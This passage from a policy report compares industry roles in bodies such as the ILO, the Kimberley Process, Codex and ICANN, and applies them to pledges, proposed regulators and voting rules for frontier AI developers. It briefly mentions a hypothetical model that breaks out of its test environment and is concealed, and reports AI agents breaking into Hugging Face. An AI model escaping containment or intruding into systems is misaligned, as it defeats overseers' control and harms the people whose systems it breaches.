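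Powerful states are another explanation. Lall argues in *Making International Institutions Work* that the most serious threat to the performance of international institutions comes from states that pursue narrow political interests. This fits the Kimberley Process well, since governments, not companies, blocked the new definition. It also fits the ractopamine case, where exporting and importing countries opposed each other, and the long wait for a majority at the ILO. No limit on industry's votes would have changed these outcomes.

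States may also explain why some institutions have safeguards. Lall's *Making Global Governance Accountable* finds that institutions are more likely to adopt accountability mechanisms when their member states, especially the most powerful, face pressure from dense networks of civil society groups. If so, strong outside groups may produce both the safeguard and the good result. Governments gave unions votes in the ILO partly because unions were already a political force before 1919. A regime that copied the ILO's voting rules without a comparable labour movement might get much less from them.

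Mattli and Woods argue in *The Politics of Global Regulation* that special interests, including small groups of powerful firms, can hijack regulation more easily at the global level than anywhere else. In their framework, regulation serves a wider public only when procedures are open and fair and people who know how weak rules harm them keep up the pressure. Without that pressure, the seats go to whoever can afford to fill them, which is roughly what happened on the Codex labelling committee. Pressure may still win a concession where open and fair procedures are missing, but the concession fades when public attention moves on.

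That pressure often depends on a shock. Abbott and Snidal credit Mattli and Woods with showing the importance of demonstration effects, and cite the Bhopal disaster and the Exxon Valdez oil spill among the crises that built public support for regulation. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone built similar support for regulating diamonds, but most buyers had probably stopped paying attention by the time campaigners sought a wider definition of conflict diamonds.

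Finally, industry may lose some votes because little depends on them. A platform company can tolerate a convention that its home country is unlikely to ratify. Where more was at stake, the usual result was delay. Employers and workers took 14 years to get from the breakdown of 2012 to a ruling, and governments in the Kimberley Process still have not agreed on a definition that campaigners first asked them to change 16 years ago. Codex was at least able to end its dispute over ractopamine with a vote in 2012.

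### Capture and deadlock

These delays are a different failure from capture. A captured body makes decisions that favour industry, while a deadlocked body cannot decide, so the old rule stays in force. Deadlock can suit companies, as it did at the ILO, or frustrate them, as it has in the Kimberley Process.

A consensus rule can produce deadlock even when everyone acts in good faith, because a proposal that nearly all participants support can still fail most of the time. Suppose each of the Kimberley Process's 60 participants independently has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal. The chance that nobody objects is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30 per cent. Under majority voting, the same proposal would almost never fail. Real governments act in blocs, so these figures are only an illustration.

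Deadlock leaves the existing rules in place. That benefits companies when a regime has no rules yet, because they stay free to do as they like, but it also prevents anyone from weakening strict rules that already exist. Employers at the ILO, for example, kept the standards committee from drawing conclusions about strikes, but they could not rewrite Convention 87.

Capture and deadlock need different remedies, some of which conflict. To limit capture, a regime can pay for its weaker participants to attend, publish every delegate's name and employer, and bar people from deciding matters in which they have a financial interest. These measures would not have helped the Kimberley Process in 2025, when everyone already knew who objected and why. A deadlocked body needs a different decision rule, a deadline after which a proposal takes effect, or another body to refer the question to.

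A veto for campaigners would protect the Kimberley Process from weaker rules, but it would also let one more party block any proposal. Majority voting would make decisions easier, but it might have led to the adoption of the definition of conflict diamonds that the industry supported in 2025, which was wider than the existing one but still left out violence by governments.

The ILO escaped its deadlock because a second body, the Governing Body, had a different rule and could send the dispute to court by majority vote. The Kimberley Process has no such body, and its participants can change the consensus rule only by consensus.

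## What formal roles do frontier AI developers have, and what roles are proposed?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, none of the main international arrangements on AI gives them a vote. They have instead signed a series of pledges, some alongside heads of government, and in the European Union they must obey a law on AI. Three developers also plan to found their own standards body.

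### The White House accord

The United States relies on voluntary commitments to oversee frontier models. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy that the government kept the rules private.

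A broader pledge followed on 29 September, when President Donald Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The main steps each company promised were robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

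The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on deadlines with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
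- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before there are any standards to audit against. The companies will write those standards themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The "key areas" that the controls must monitor are also not fully defined, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A company could therefore pass its audit by meeting an undemanding standard that it wrote itself.

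Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and might have treated a broken public promise as one.

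The accord doesn't fit in the ranking from consultation to veto, because it creates no body that makes decisions. Each company could veto its own obligations by declining to sign, but gained no say over the other companies' obligations. The agreed steps all take place inside each company, and none of them lets Google inspect OpenAI, although *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump's prediction that the companies would be "policing each other". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

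### Signing alongside heads of government

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting at which companies and national leaders signed the same document, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The official list in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) has nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

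Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut a model down, even while they are still training it or using it only in-house. The shutdown promise goes further than many safety rules, which apply only once a product goes on sale. The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in ways consistent with existing practice, so a company can argue that it already does enough.

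Companies and governments also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Enforcement therefore depends on each country's authorities, whose powers may be limited. Britain signed the Paris Call, but nine days later its parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the lack of statutory powers for access to models among the gaps in British regulation. If a British official doubts a developer's test results, the developer can refuse to let the official repeat the tests, which amounts to a veto over government testing even though no rule grants one.

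CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the Paris Call as too weak. Its signatories agreed on no shared limit, such as a level of danger at which every developer would have to stop. There is also reason to expect that signatories will fall short of their commitments. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by early 2025, and several missed that deadline.

Still, the Paris Call is unusual in that Microsoft signed it on the same terms as Japan, whereas a company has no standing of its own at Codex. Signing gives Microsoft status but no decisions to make. That could change, because the signatories plan for "policy makers, researchers and developers" to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models together. If they do, developers will have the equivalent of a seat on a working group.

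Developers have helped draft the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "human-centred" AI. King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed the text with them in confidence and published it on 4 December. The principles cover safety, honesty, human accountability and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, according to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026).

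It is unclear which companies signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC report that names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names these companies and Amazon only as contributors. The difference matters little in practice, because the foundation did not mean to prescribe a system of regulation and nobody can enforce the principles.

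The principles are also broad enough that people who disagree can share them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended the September meeting, and the final text calls for prudence at the frontier. Three days before the meeting, he had described warnings that AI could destroy humanity as irresponsible.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of the four pledges backed by a law. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting around 1,000 participants. They also held separate workshops with the companies whose models it covers, which gave those developers more access than an ordinary consultation would.

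Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that signs can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, and one that refuses has to show this another way. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to write a safety framework, assess serious risks before release, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

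Developers have no binding say in how the code is written, but the Act underneath it binds them whether or not they signed it. Their position is much like that of a company that sells diamonds in Antwerp, whose trade association can only observe the Kimberley Process.

| Developer | White House accord | Paris Call | EU code (signatures in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
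| Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No | No | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes | No | Safety chapter only |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three. Meta signed the unenforceable accord but refused to sign the code that helps the Commission check compliance with the law. This fits the complaint that companies prefer promises without consequences, though Meta is only one company and also had legal objections to the code.

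Suppose a developer discovers that a new model can break out of its test environment, but keeps using it internally and tells no one. Under the White House accord, an auditor might notice and tell a committee of the company's board. A signatory of the Paris Call has promised to have a way to shut the model down, but has not agreed on when it must do so. The Commission has enforcement powers under the AI Act, but the Act mostly concerns models that companies place on the EU market, so those powers may not cover an unreleased model. The pledges therefore cover more of what a company does internally than the Act does, but they have no enforcement.

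### Bodies of governments

Governments have also been building institutions that give companies little formal role. In July 2026, 29 states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. No company is among the founders, but a Chinese developer that wants something from the organisation can go through its own government, as food companies do at Codex.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is more open. The General Assembly created it in 2025 as a forum where governments and "relevant stakeholders" discuss cooperation, with meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Companies count as stakeholders and can speak, but the Dialogue does not make rules, so their role is only consultative.

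The Security Council has also heard from developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told its members on 23 September that the company would slow down, and he asked for national and international standards for the most advanced models. The Council's rules let it invite outsiders to supply information. An invited speaker has a weaker formal role than an observer, who can usually return to the next meeting without a new invitation.

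The day before Altman spoke, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for international oversight of frontier AI and raised the possibility of a new body to carry it out. Such a body could give developers any role from consultation to a vote, or none. No companies signed this call, although companies did sign the Paris Call seven weeks later.

Britain has proposed its own agreement, the Manchester Compact. It also wants to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Neither step has so far given developers a formal seat. The G20's official business forum, the B20, sends G20 leaders recommendations every year, but this too is consultation, and AI developers would have to compete for attention there with banks, manufacturers and energy companies.

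### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information reported in September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would go much further than any of the arrangements above.

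The companies modelled the planned Authority on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which sets and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning the industry it regulates pays for it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, and brokerages that deal with the public must normally belong to it. The planned Authority has no government supervisor and no membership requirement.

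The founders originally wanted a body under federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order failed to win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) says that the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

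Two companies that later signed the accord had no formal seat anywhere, but if that account is right, they helped block the creation of a regulator that three of their rivals had asked for.

As 李 describes the plan, the Authority would do four things:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
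- certify independent auditors

The last of these is relevant to the White House accord, under which companies have to hire their auditors by 31 December, quite possibly before the Authority exists to certify any. Once the Authority exists, it will decide who is fit to audit the six companies, three of which will have founded it.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some frontier models, but some members thought it had too few resources and wanted to add more tests. The group was also considering candidates for the top posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. It had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

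The Authority's most contentious power may be deciding who is subject to the rules. It would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, but the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The founders had not decided who could join, so a smaller developer could face tests that its competitors designed, much as generic drug makers had to follow standards that patent holders had helped to write.

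Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but asks who will write them and whose interests they will protect. Cohere has its own interest in the answer because it competes with all three founders, but its complaint that established firms will use rules to keep others out is one Stigler would have predicted.

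As of the latest detailed reports, in late September, nobody had set out what the Authority could do to a developer that broke its rules, so it is hard to place in the ranking of roles. Its founders might have votes or vetoes, depending on rules they have yet to write, but the Authority itself may have no power over anyone.

### What the three chief executives had asked for

The plan is weaker than what the leaders of the same three companies proposed in the summer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a proposal within five weeks. All three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*).

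| | Tests before release | Power over dangerous models | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | By independent outsiders | Can restrict access | The United States creates the body; FINRA is the model |
| Altman | By independent outsiders | Can restrict access | The United States leads |
| Amodei | By independent outsiders | Can block a release outright | A federal agency does the work |
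| Planned Authority | Would support outside testing | Not set out | None planned |

The framework Hassabis set out in July is the Authority's closest predecessor. Hassabis wrote that the testing body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests need. This practical argument is quite a good one, since a public agency would struggle to match what developers pay their researchers. But the testers would then depend for their budget on the companies whose products they can hold back. The framework included federal supervision to offset that dependence, while the current plan keeps the industry funding without the supervision.

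Altman's plan shares the main elements, and OpenAI has since asked the US government to lead a push for global standards on self-improving AI systems. The three men disagreed mainly about how much power the government should hold. Amodei wanted a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft may fly.

An agency of that kind does not need to give developers a seat, but it may still depend on them. The FAA let Boeing employees carry out much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei's plan would give the government a clear power to say no, but whether officials knew enough to use it would depend on who did the testing.

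The Authority may prove to be only a first stage, as its defenders can argue. The White House asked the companies to agree among themselves first, and tested standards would be easier to write into law than standards drafted from nothing. Zuckerberg similarly told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. But once the industry has its own body, the government can also point to it as a reason to do nothing more. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group that the same three companies founded with Microsoft, doubted that such organisations solve much and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new one to answer public worry.

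### Should developers have seats?

The best-known argument for giving developers a place in international governance is *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs article by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. They argued that a handful of companies, not governments, control the most advanced AI, including the computing power and expertise behind it, and that rules states make without those companies will be poorly informed and hard to apply. They admitted that companies have no democratic mandate, but thought that governance would fail without them.

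Suleyman, who co-wrote the argument, was running an AI company at the time and now leads Microsoft's AI division, so the argument suited him, but it is still partly right. Trump used a cruder version to defend self-policing, telling reporters that frontier models are so complex that outsiders find it very hard to get into them.

However, a regulator can learn what a company knows by hearing it or compelling it to hand over its test results, and neither requires giving the company a vote. Formula makers gave the Codex committee plenty of information and still lost on protein. A company that knows about a danger may also fail to act on it. Duball recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

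Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, distrusts both a slow public regulator and an industry left to itself. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers against them. Participation would be voluntary. As long as a developer stayed certified, people harmed when a customer misused its model could not sue it. The government could withdraw the licence of a private body that became too lenient.

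If a developer's chatbot helped a customer write software that shut down a hospital, a certificate would protect the developer from the hospital's lawsuit, which it would otherwise have to defend in court. This protection gives companies a reason to accept voluntary rules. The Paris Call and the planned Authority offer no such incentive.

The hospital bears the loss. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told the broadcaster NPR that reducing AI's risks requires robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Ball could answer that lawsuits come after the damage, and that courts may take years to decide who was at fault. The two disagree about whether a developer would be more careful if it risked being refused a certificate or if it risked a jury awarding damages against it. Ball's answer depends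 on certifiers competing for developers' business without lowering their standards, and on a government willing to close those that lower them. The United States government has so far declined to supervise any such body.

Some object in principle to companies making such decisions. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has warned against leaving AI's future to "a handful of companies". Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, holds that the decisions belong to governments. On this view, companies can give evidence but should not have a seat with a vote, because they would then help decide matters that affect everyone, though nobody elected them and most people are not their customers.

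Supporters of seats can reply that companies influence decisions even without a formal role. The fate of the White House's draft order is an example, as Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it without having a vote. A formal seat would at least put such opposition on the record. Supporters can also question how much governments decide at present. Burnham's own government signed the Paris Call although, according to a committee of its parliament, it lacked the legal power to get access to the models in question.

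That reply fairly describes the present, but governments could also give themselves the powers they lack. The EU did this without giving developers a vote in return.

In a September 2026 essay in Noema magazine, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposed a citizens' assembly on AI that would be independent of both companies and states. The members of such an assembly are ordinary people chosen by lot, who hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. Because they do not sell models or stand for re-election, they have less to gain from the race to build AI. An assembly would also address a complaint that street vendors make about the ILO, that the people most affected by a decision are not represented when it is made.

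Because the assembly is independent, it relies on others to carry out its decisions. In 2019 President Macron convened 150 citizens to propose climate measures and promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". They produced 149 proposals, and the government rejected or weakened many of them. An assembly that belonged to no state would have even less power over governments, and it could not compel a developer to send its engineers to testify. Landemore's side can answer that legitimacy is also a form of power, and that a company would find it awkward to defy a fair sample of the public. That pressure might work on a developer that depends on public trust, but less well on one that sells mainly to armies or other companies.

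AI companies want different things, though both sides tend to speak of "the companies" as one group. In September Amodei called for a slower pace of development and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed, while Huang objected to the warnings behind such calls. Cohere regards the founders of the Standards Authority as a cartel. Hugging Face signed the Paris Call alongside the company whose agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. If an international body gave the industry one seat, as the ILO gives one delegate to each country's employers, these companies would first have to agree on who should fill it.

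## Which features could carry over to frontier AI developers?

A safeguard that worked on employers or food companies may fail with AI developers, because frontier AI lacks most of the conditions the older regimes relied on. In some ways, though, frontier AI should be easier to police than any of the four industries.

### How frontier AI differs

Very few companies develop frontier AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks international governance could focus on the five to ten largest, because almost nobody else can afford to train a frontier model. Inspectors could plausibly visit all of them, whereas no labour inspectorate can visit every employer. Agreement is also easier in a small group. If each participant independently has a 2 per cent chance of objecting, six companies reach consensus about 89 per cent of the time, compared with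 30 per cent for the Kimberley Process's 60 participants. The drawback is that each company has much more influence, since a leading AI developer might have only four or five rivals to win over.

Most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China. A regime would cover most of the industry from the start if both governments supported it, but would miss a large part if either rejected it. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) warned in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the states leading in AI may be the most averse to global rules, so a strict regime might have to do without them.

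AI has no counterpart to the unions, because no organisation represents all the people a frontier model might harm. They include patients, office workers and anyone vulnerable to a cyberattack.

Secrecy is a new difficulty for an AI regime. The ILO relies on publishing its findings, but a report explaining how a model broke into a power company's network could help somebody else do the same. And whoever tests every developer's unreleased models will be a prime target for spies.

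Slow negotiations are also a problem. Cihon and colleagues point out that 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months in the round of trade talks that began in 1986. If an AI regime took that long to negotiate, the models it was designed to regulate would be out of use by the time it took effect.

Finally, the companies employ most of the people who understand the technology. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that a first-rate AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, far more than governments usually pay. Food manufacturers also know more about their products than officials do, but a government can hire a toxicologist at an ordinary salary.

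### From four models to five questions

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, set out four types of institution when the debate was young:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, to build scientific agreement on risks and opportunities, as the UN's climate panel does
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance
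- a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies to spread access to advanced AI
- an AI Safety Project, to give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need for safety work

The group included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Duncan Snidal, who had devised the governance triangle with Abbott. They wrote that the standards body could be intergovernmental or multistakeholder. That choice would determine whether developers have a vote. They also doubted that such a body could keep up with the technology or persuade countries to join. The UN General Assembly has since decided to set up an independent scientific panel on AI, which resembles the first model.

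By July 2026 the discussion had become much more specific, at least in Washington, where the White House was considering a regulator modelled on FINRA. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, listed five questions that the regulator's designers had to settle. Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi had advised the federal standards institute on AI.

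| Question | Problem | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Developers would pay the body that judges them | Pay for safety specifications with non-industry money |
| National security | Test results may be dangerous in themselves | Fix separate levels of disclosure before the first secret finding |
| Legitimacy | Allies and the public may distrust an American industry-funded body | Reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups |
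| Access and talent | Companies choose what testers see and employ most of the experts | Tie access to multiyear funding and make evaluation a profession |
| Measurement | There is no settled science of testing frontier models | Certify processes, monitor continuously and call early results provisional |

The questions matter more now that three developers are planning a Standards Authority with no government supervisor to correct a bad answer.

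### Who would sit opposite the developers?

A countervailing bloc could include unions, consumer groups, civil-liberties organisations and independent safety researchers, though they would not agree on everything. A union may care most about jobs and a safety researcher about biological weapons, so a developer could offer one a concession in return for dropping its support for the other's demand.

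FINRA instead gives public members a majority on its board. According to Thomas, the board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and a public governor may have no material business relationship with a member firm. If one public governor sides with the industry, the vote is tied at 11, and if two do, the industry wins 12 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues report concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest shift over time and move the board away from public priorities. A majority of public seats therefore doesn't guarantee that the board will keep serving the public.

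Being independent of an industry is also different from opposing it. A retired judge with no shares in AI companies may be perfectly impartial, but represents no members who will complain if the judge misses a meeting or concedes too easily. The ILO's worker delegates, by contrast, answer to unions. A public majority like FINRA's provides impartial members, so an AI body that wanted members who would oppose the developers would have to add them.

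Who chooses the independent governors matters as much as how many there are. Under Thomas's plan, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, who would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. Thomas wants governors whom the companies respect, but this rule would let developers reject any critic they found too troublesome. Employers at the ILO have no such power over the workers' seats. It would be safer to let public-interest organisations elect their own representatives, provided somebody checked that the organisations were genuine, because industries have set up false grassroots groups before.

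Developers' own safety staff might supply some of the missing opposition. Thomas proposes that each company name safety officers, who would sit on a joint committee with direct access to the board. The officers could also be required to hold a licence to sign off on safety tests. An officer who refused to approve a dangerous model could then take the licence to another employer. They would still be much less independent than a union, because the company would pay their salaries.

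The bloc would need money for research as well as travel, because its members would be arguing with companies about technical evidence. An annual grant from the developers would make the members dependent on their opponents. Thomas's levy on companies that supply computing power, which is meant to fund the whole regulator, could also fund the bloc. The law would set upper and lower limits on the levy, so no single developer could punish a critic by withholding money.

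### A council of three groups

The voting rule can give developers anything from a minority voice to a veto. Suppose an international AI council has 100 votes and every member votes. Fifty governments have one vote each, five developers have five each, and 25 public-interest organisations have one each.

If 100 votes were split in the ILO's proportions, governments would have 50, developers 25 and public-interest organisations 25. With a two-thirds threshold, it would take 67 votes to adopt a proposal and 34 to block it. Governments could block a proposal on their own, while developers would need nine more votes, for example from nine governments, as would public-interest organisations. Governments and public-interest organisations together would have enough votes to impose a rule that every developer opposes. Governments and developers could likewise outvote the public-interest organisations.

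Under an added requirement, borrowed from the Maritime Labour Convention, at least half of the votes in each group must support a proposal. The developers' group must then supply at least 13 of its 25 votes, which takes three companies. Any three companies can therefore block a proposal by refusing to support it, even if all the governments are in favour, and so can any 13 public-interest organisations. Governments can also block a proposal more easily, since it now takes 26 of them instead of 34.

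Under consensus, any one of the 80 participants can block a proposal, so a developer or the smallest campaign group has the same veto as a government.

Next, suppose votes within the developers' group are allocated by computing power, and one company, Cirro, gains far more of it than its four rivals. Cirro now has 13 votes, and each rival has three.

| Rule | Blocking with five equal developers | Blocking when Cirro has 13 of the 25 votes |
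|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all votes | All five developers and 9 other votes | Cirro and 21 other votes |
| Two thirds, plus half of each group | Any three developers | Cirro alone |
| Consensus | Any one developer | Any one developer |

The added requirement was meant to protect the industry as a group, but it now protects Cirro. If Cirro withholds its votes, the group has only 12 votes in favour and the proposal fails. Cirro can also meet the requirement by itself, so a rule that all four rivals oppose can pass if Cirro and 54 of the 75 voters outside the industry support it. A dominant company might find that power more useful than the veto, because it could support an expensive testing rule that only it could afford.

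Under the simple two-thirds rule, Cirro still needs many allies unless the developers agree to vote as a bloc and follow their own majority. Cirro's 13 votes would then control all 25 developer votes, and it could block a proposal with the support of nine governments.

A cap on votes would fix most of this. If a company and its affiliates could together hold no more than five votes, Cirro would again need two other developers to block a proposal under the second rule. ICANN similarly limits how many people from one corporate family may sit on its council. Thomas would have developers elect their representatives instead of giving each firm a seat, partly to stop one company from pushing through rules that favour it. He would also leave the definition of a frontier developer to the government supervisor. Companies that already qualify would otherwise be tempted to change the definition, either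 to exclude a rival from voting or to burden it with rules. He would start with any company that has a model trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

### Contracts that bind

Companies sign ICANN's contracts because they need an entry in the DNS root. An AI contract would have to offer developers something they need as much. Developers now grant access to their models one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues want agreements that commit a developer to providing both funding and model access, including access to unreleased models, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either. Such agreements would bind the developers that signed them but give others little reason to sign.

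Governments could give developers a reason to take part. Thomas suggests that the US president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that shields developers from antitrust liability. Federal agencies could then limit their purchases to companies that meet the agreed standards. Google's proposal goes further in its second stage. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of deployment in the United States.

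At that later stage the body would exercise something like public power, which raises a constitutional problem. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan 2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. In August 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that Congress cannot simply copy FINRA for AI, because rulemaking, inspection and punishment by a private body raise different legal questions. Thomas answers that a government agency would approve every rule and hear appeals. A purely contractual body would probably avoid the objection, but it could not threaten exclusion from the American market.

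Under Thomas's plan, foreign companies would have no vote but would still have to follow the rules. He considers this normal, since foreign firms already list on American stock exchanges under rules they did not help write. This arrangement would be harder to defend in a body that claimed to be international.

### Is ICANN a model?

In a July 2024 op-ed, Sam Altman mentioned ICANN as an example for setting AI norms, according to Fortune (2024). But that October, ICANN's board chair, Sinha (2024), wrote that AI governance generally falls outside ICANN's remit.

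The idea came up again in an early 2026 exchange on CircleID. In *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, McElroy asked what AI could learn from the internet's experience, and noted that ICANN manages a root that must be unique while AI has no root. Mok (2026) replied in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that ICANN arose from unusually good conditions. The American government wanted to hand over control, and the internet's pioneers were ready to take it. Domain names have to be unique, so companies pay to register them, and the fees support both the system and the people who take part in governing it. Mok added that hardly anyone wants a single AI, though users did want a single internet. Most governments would like more competition, and many see a national AI industry as a way to protect their independence.

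Sophia Bekele read this as an endorsement of ICANN and published a rebuttal on 6 March. Bekele argued that ICANN's mandate is too narrow and its remedies too weak for AI, and that AI needs a forum that can examine misconduct as well as board decisions. Bekele also wanted developing countries to help write the rules from the start.

Mok answered the next day that the article had never proposed ICANN as a model and offered only the lesson that AI governance should share power more widely, since civil society has almost no place in it. Bekele then quoted a LinkedIn post from July 2024 in which Mok seemed to call ICANN a "potential model". The quoted passage matches the wording of Altman's op-ed from that month, so Mok may only have been sharing it.

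The two therefore agree that nobody should copy ICANN, but they disagree about how badly it works. Bekele has a stake in that question as the founder of DotConnectAfrica, whose application for .africa ICANN rejected for lack of support from African governments. The rival that won had that support, according to *Sorry, you still can't sue ICANN, two-faced .africa bidder told* (Murphy, 2019). A later report on the appeal by Murphy, a trade journalist, adds that DotConnectAfrica had declined to compete when the African Union invited bids.

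In *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?*, Mok (2026) remains open to sharing power and asks whether governments could make "regulations with multistakeholder characteristics", where officials would still make the final decisions but civil society and technical experts would take a larger part. This arrangement would be more modest than ICANN's and probably more realistic, because governments now treat AI as a matter of national security.

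### Somewhere to appeal

The .africa case is still useful to anyone designing an adjudicator for AI. ICANN made applicants sign away their right to sue, so DotConnectAfrica could tell the review panel that it had no other forum for its claim. That argument won it seven procedural advantages, including interim relief, according to Justia's *DotConnectAfrica Trust v. Internet Corporation for Assigned Names & Numbers* (2021), but DotConnectAfrica lost its chance of a trial because it had made it.

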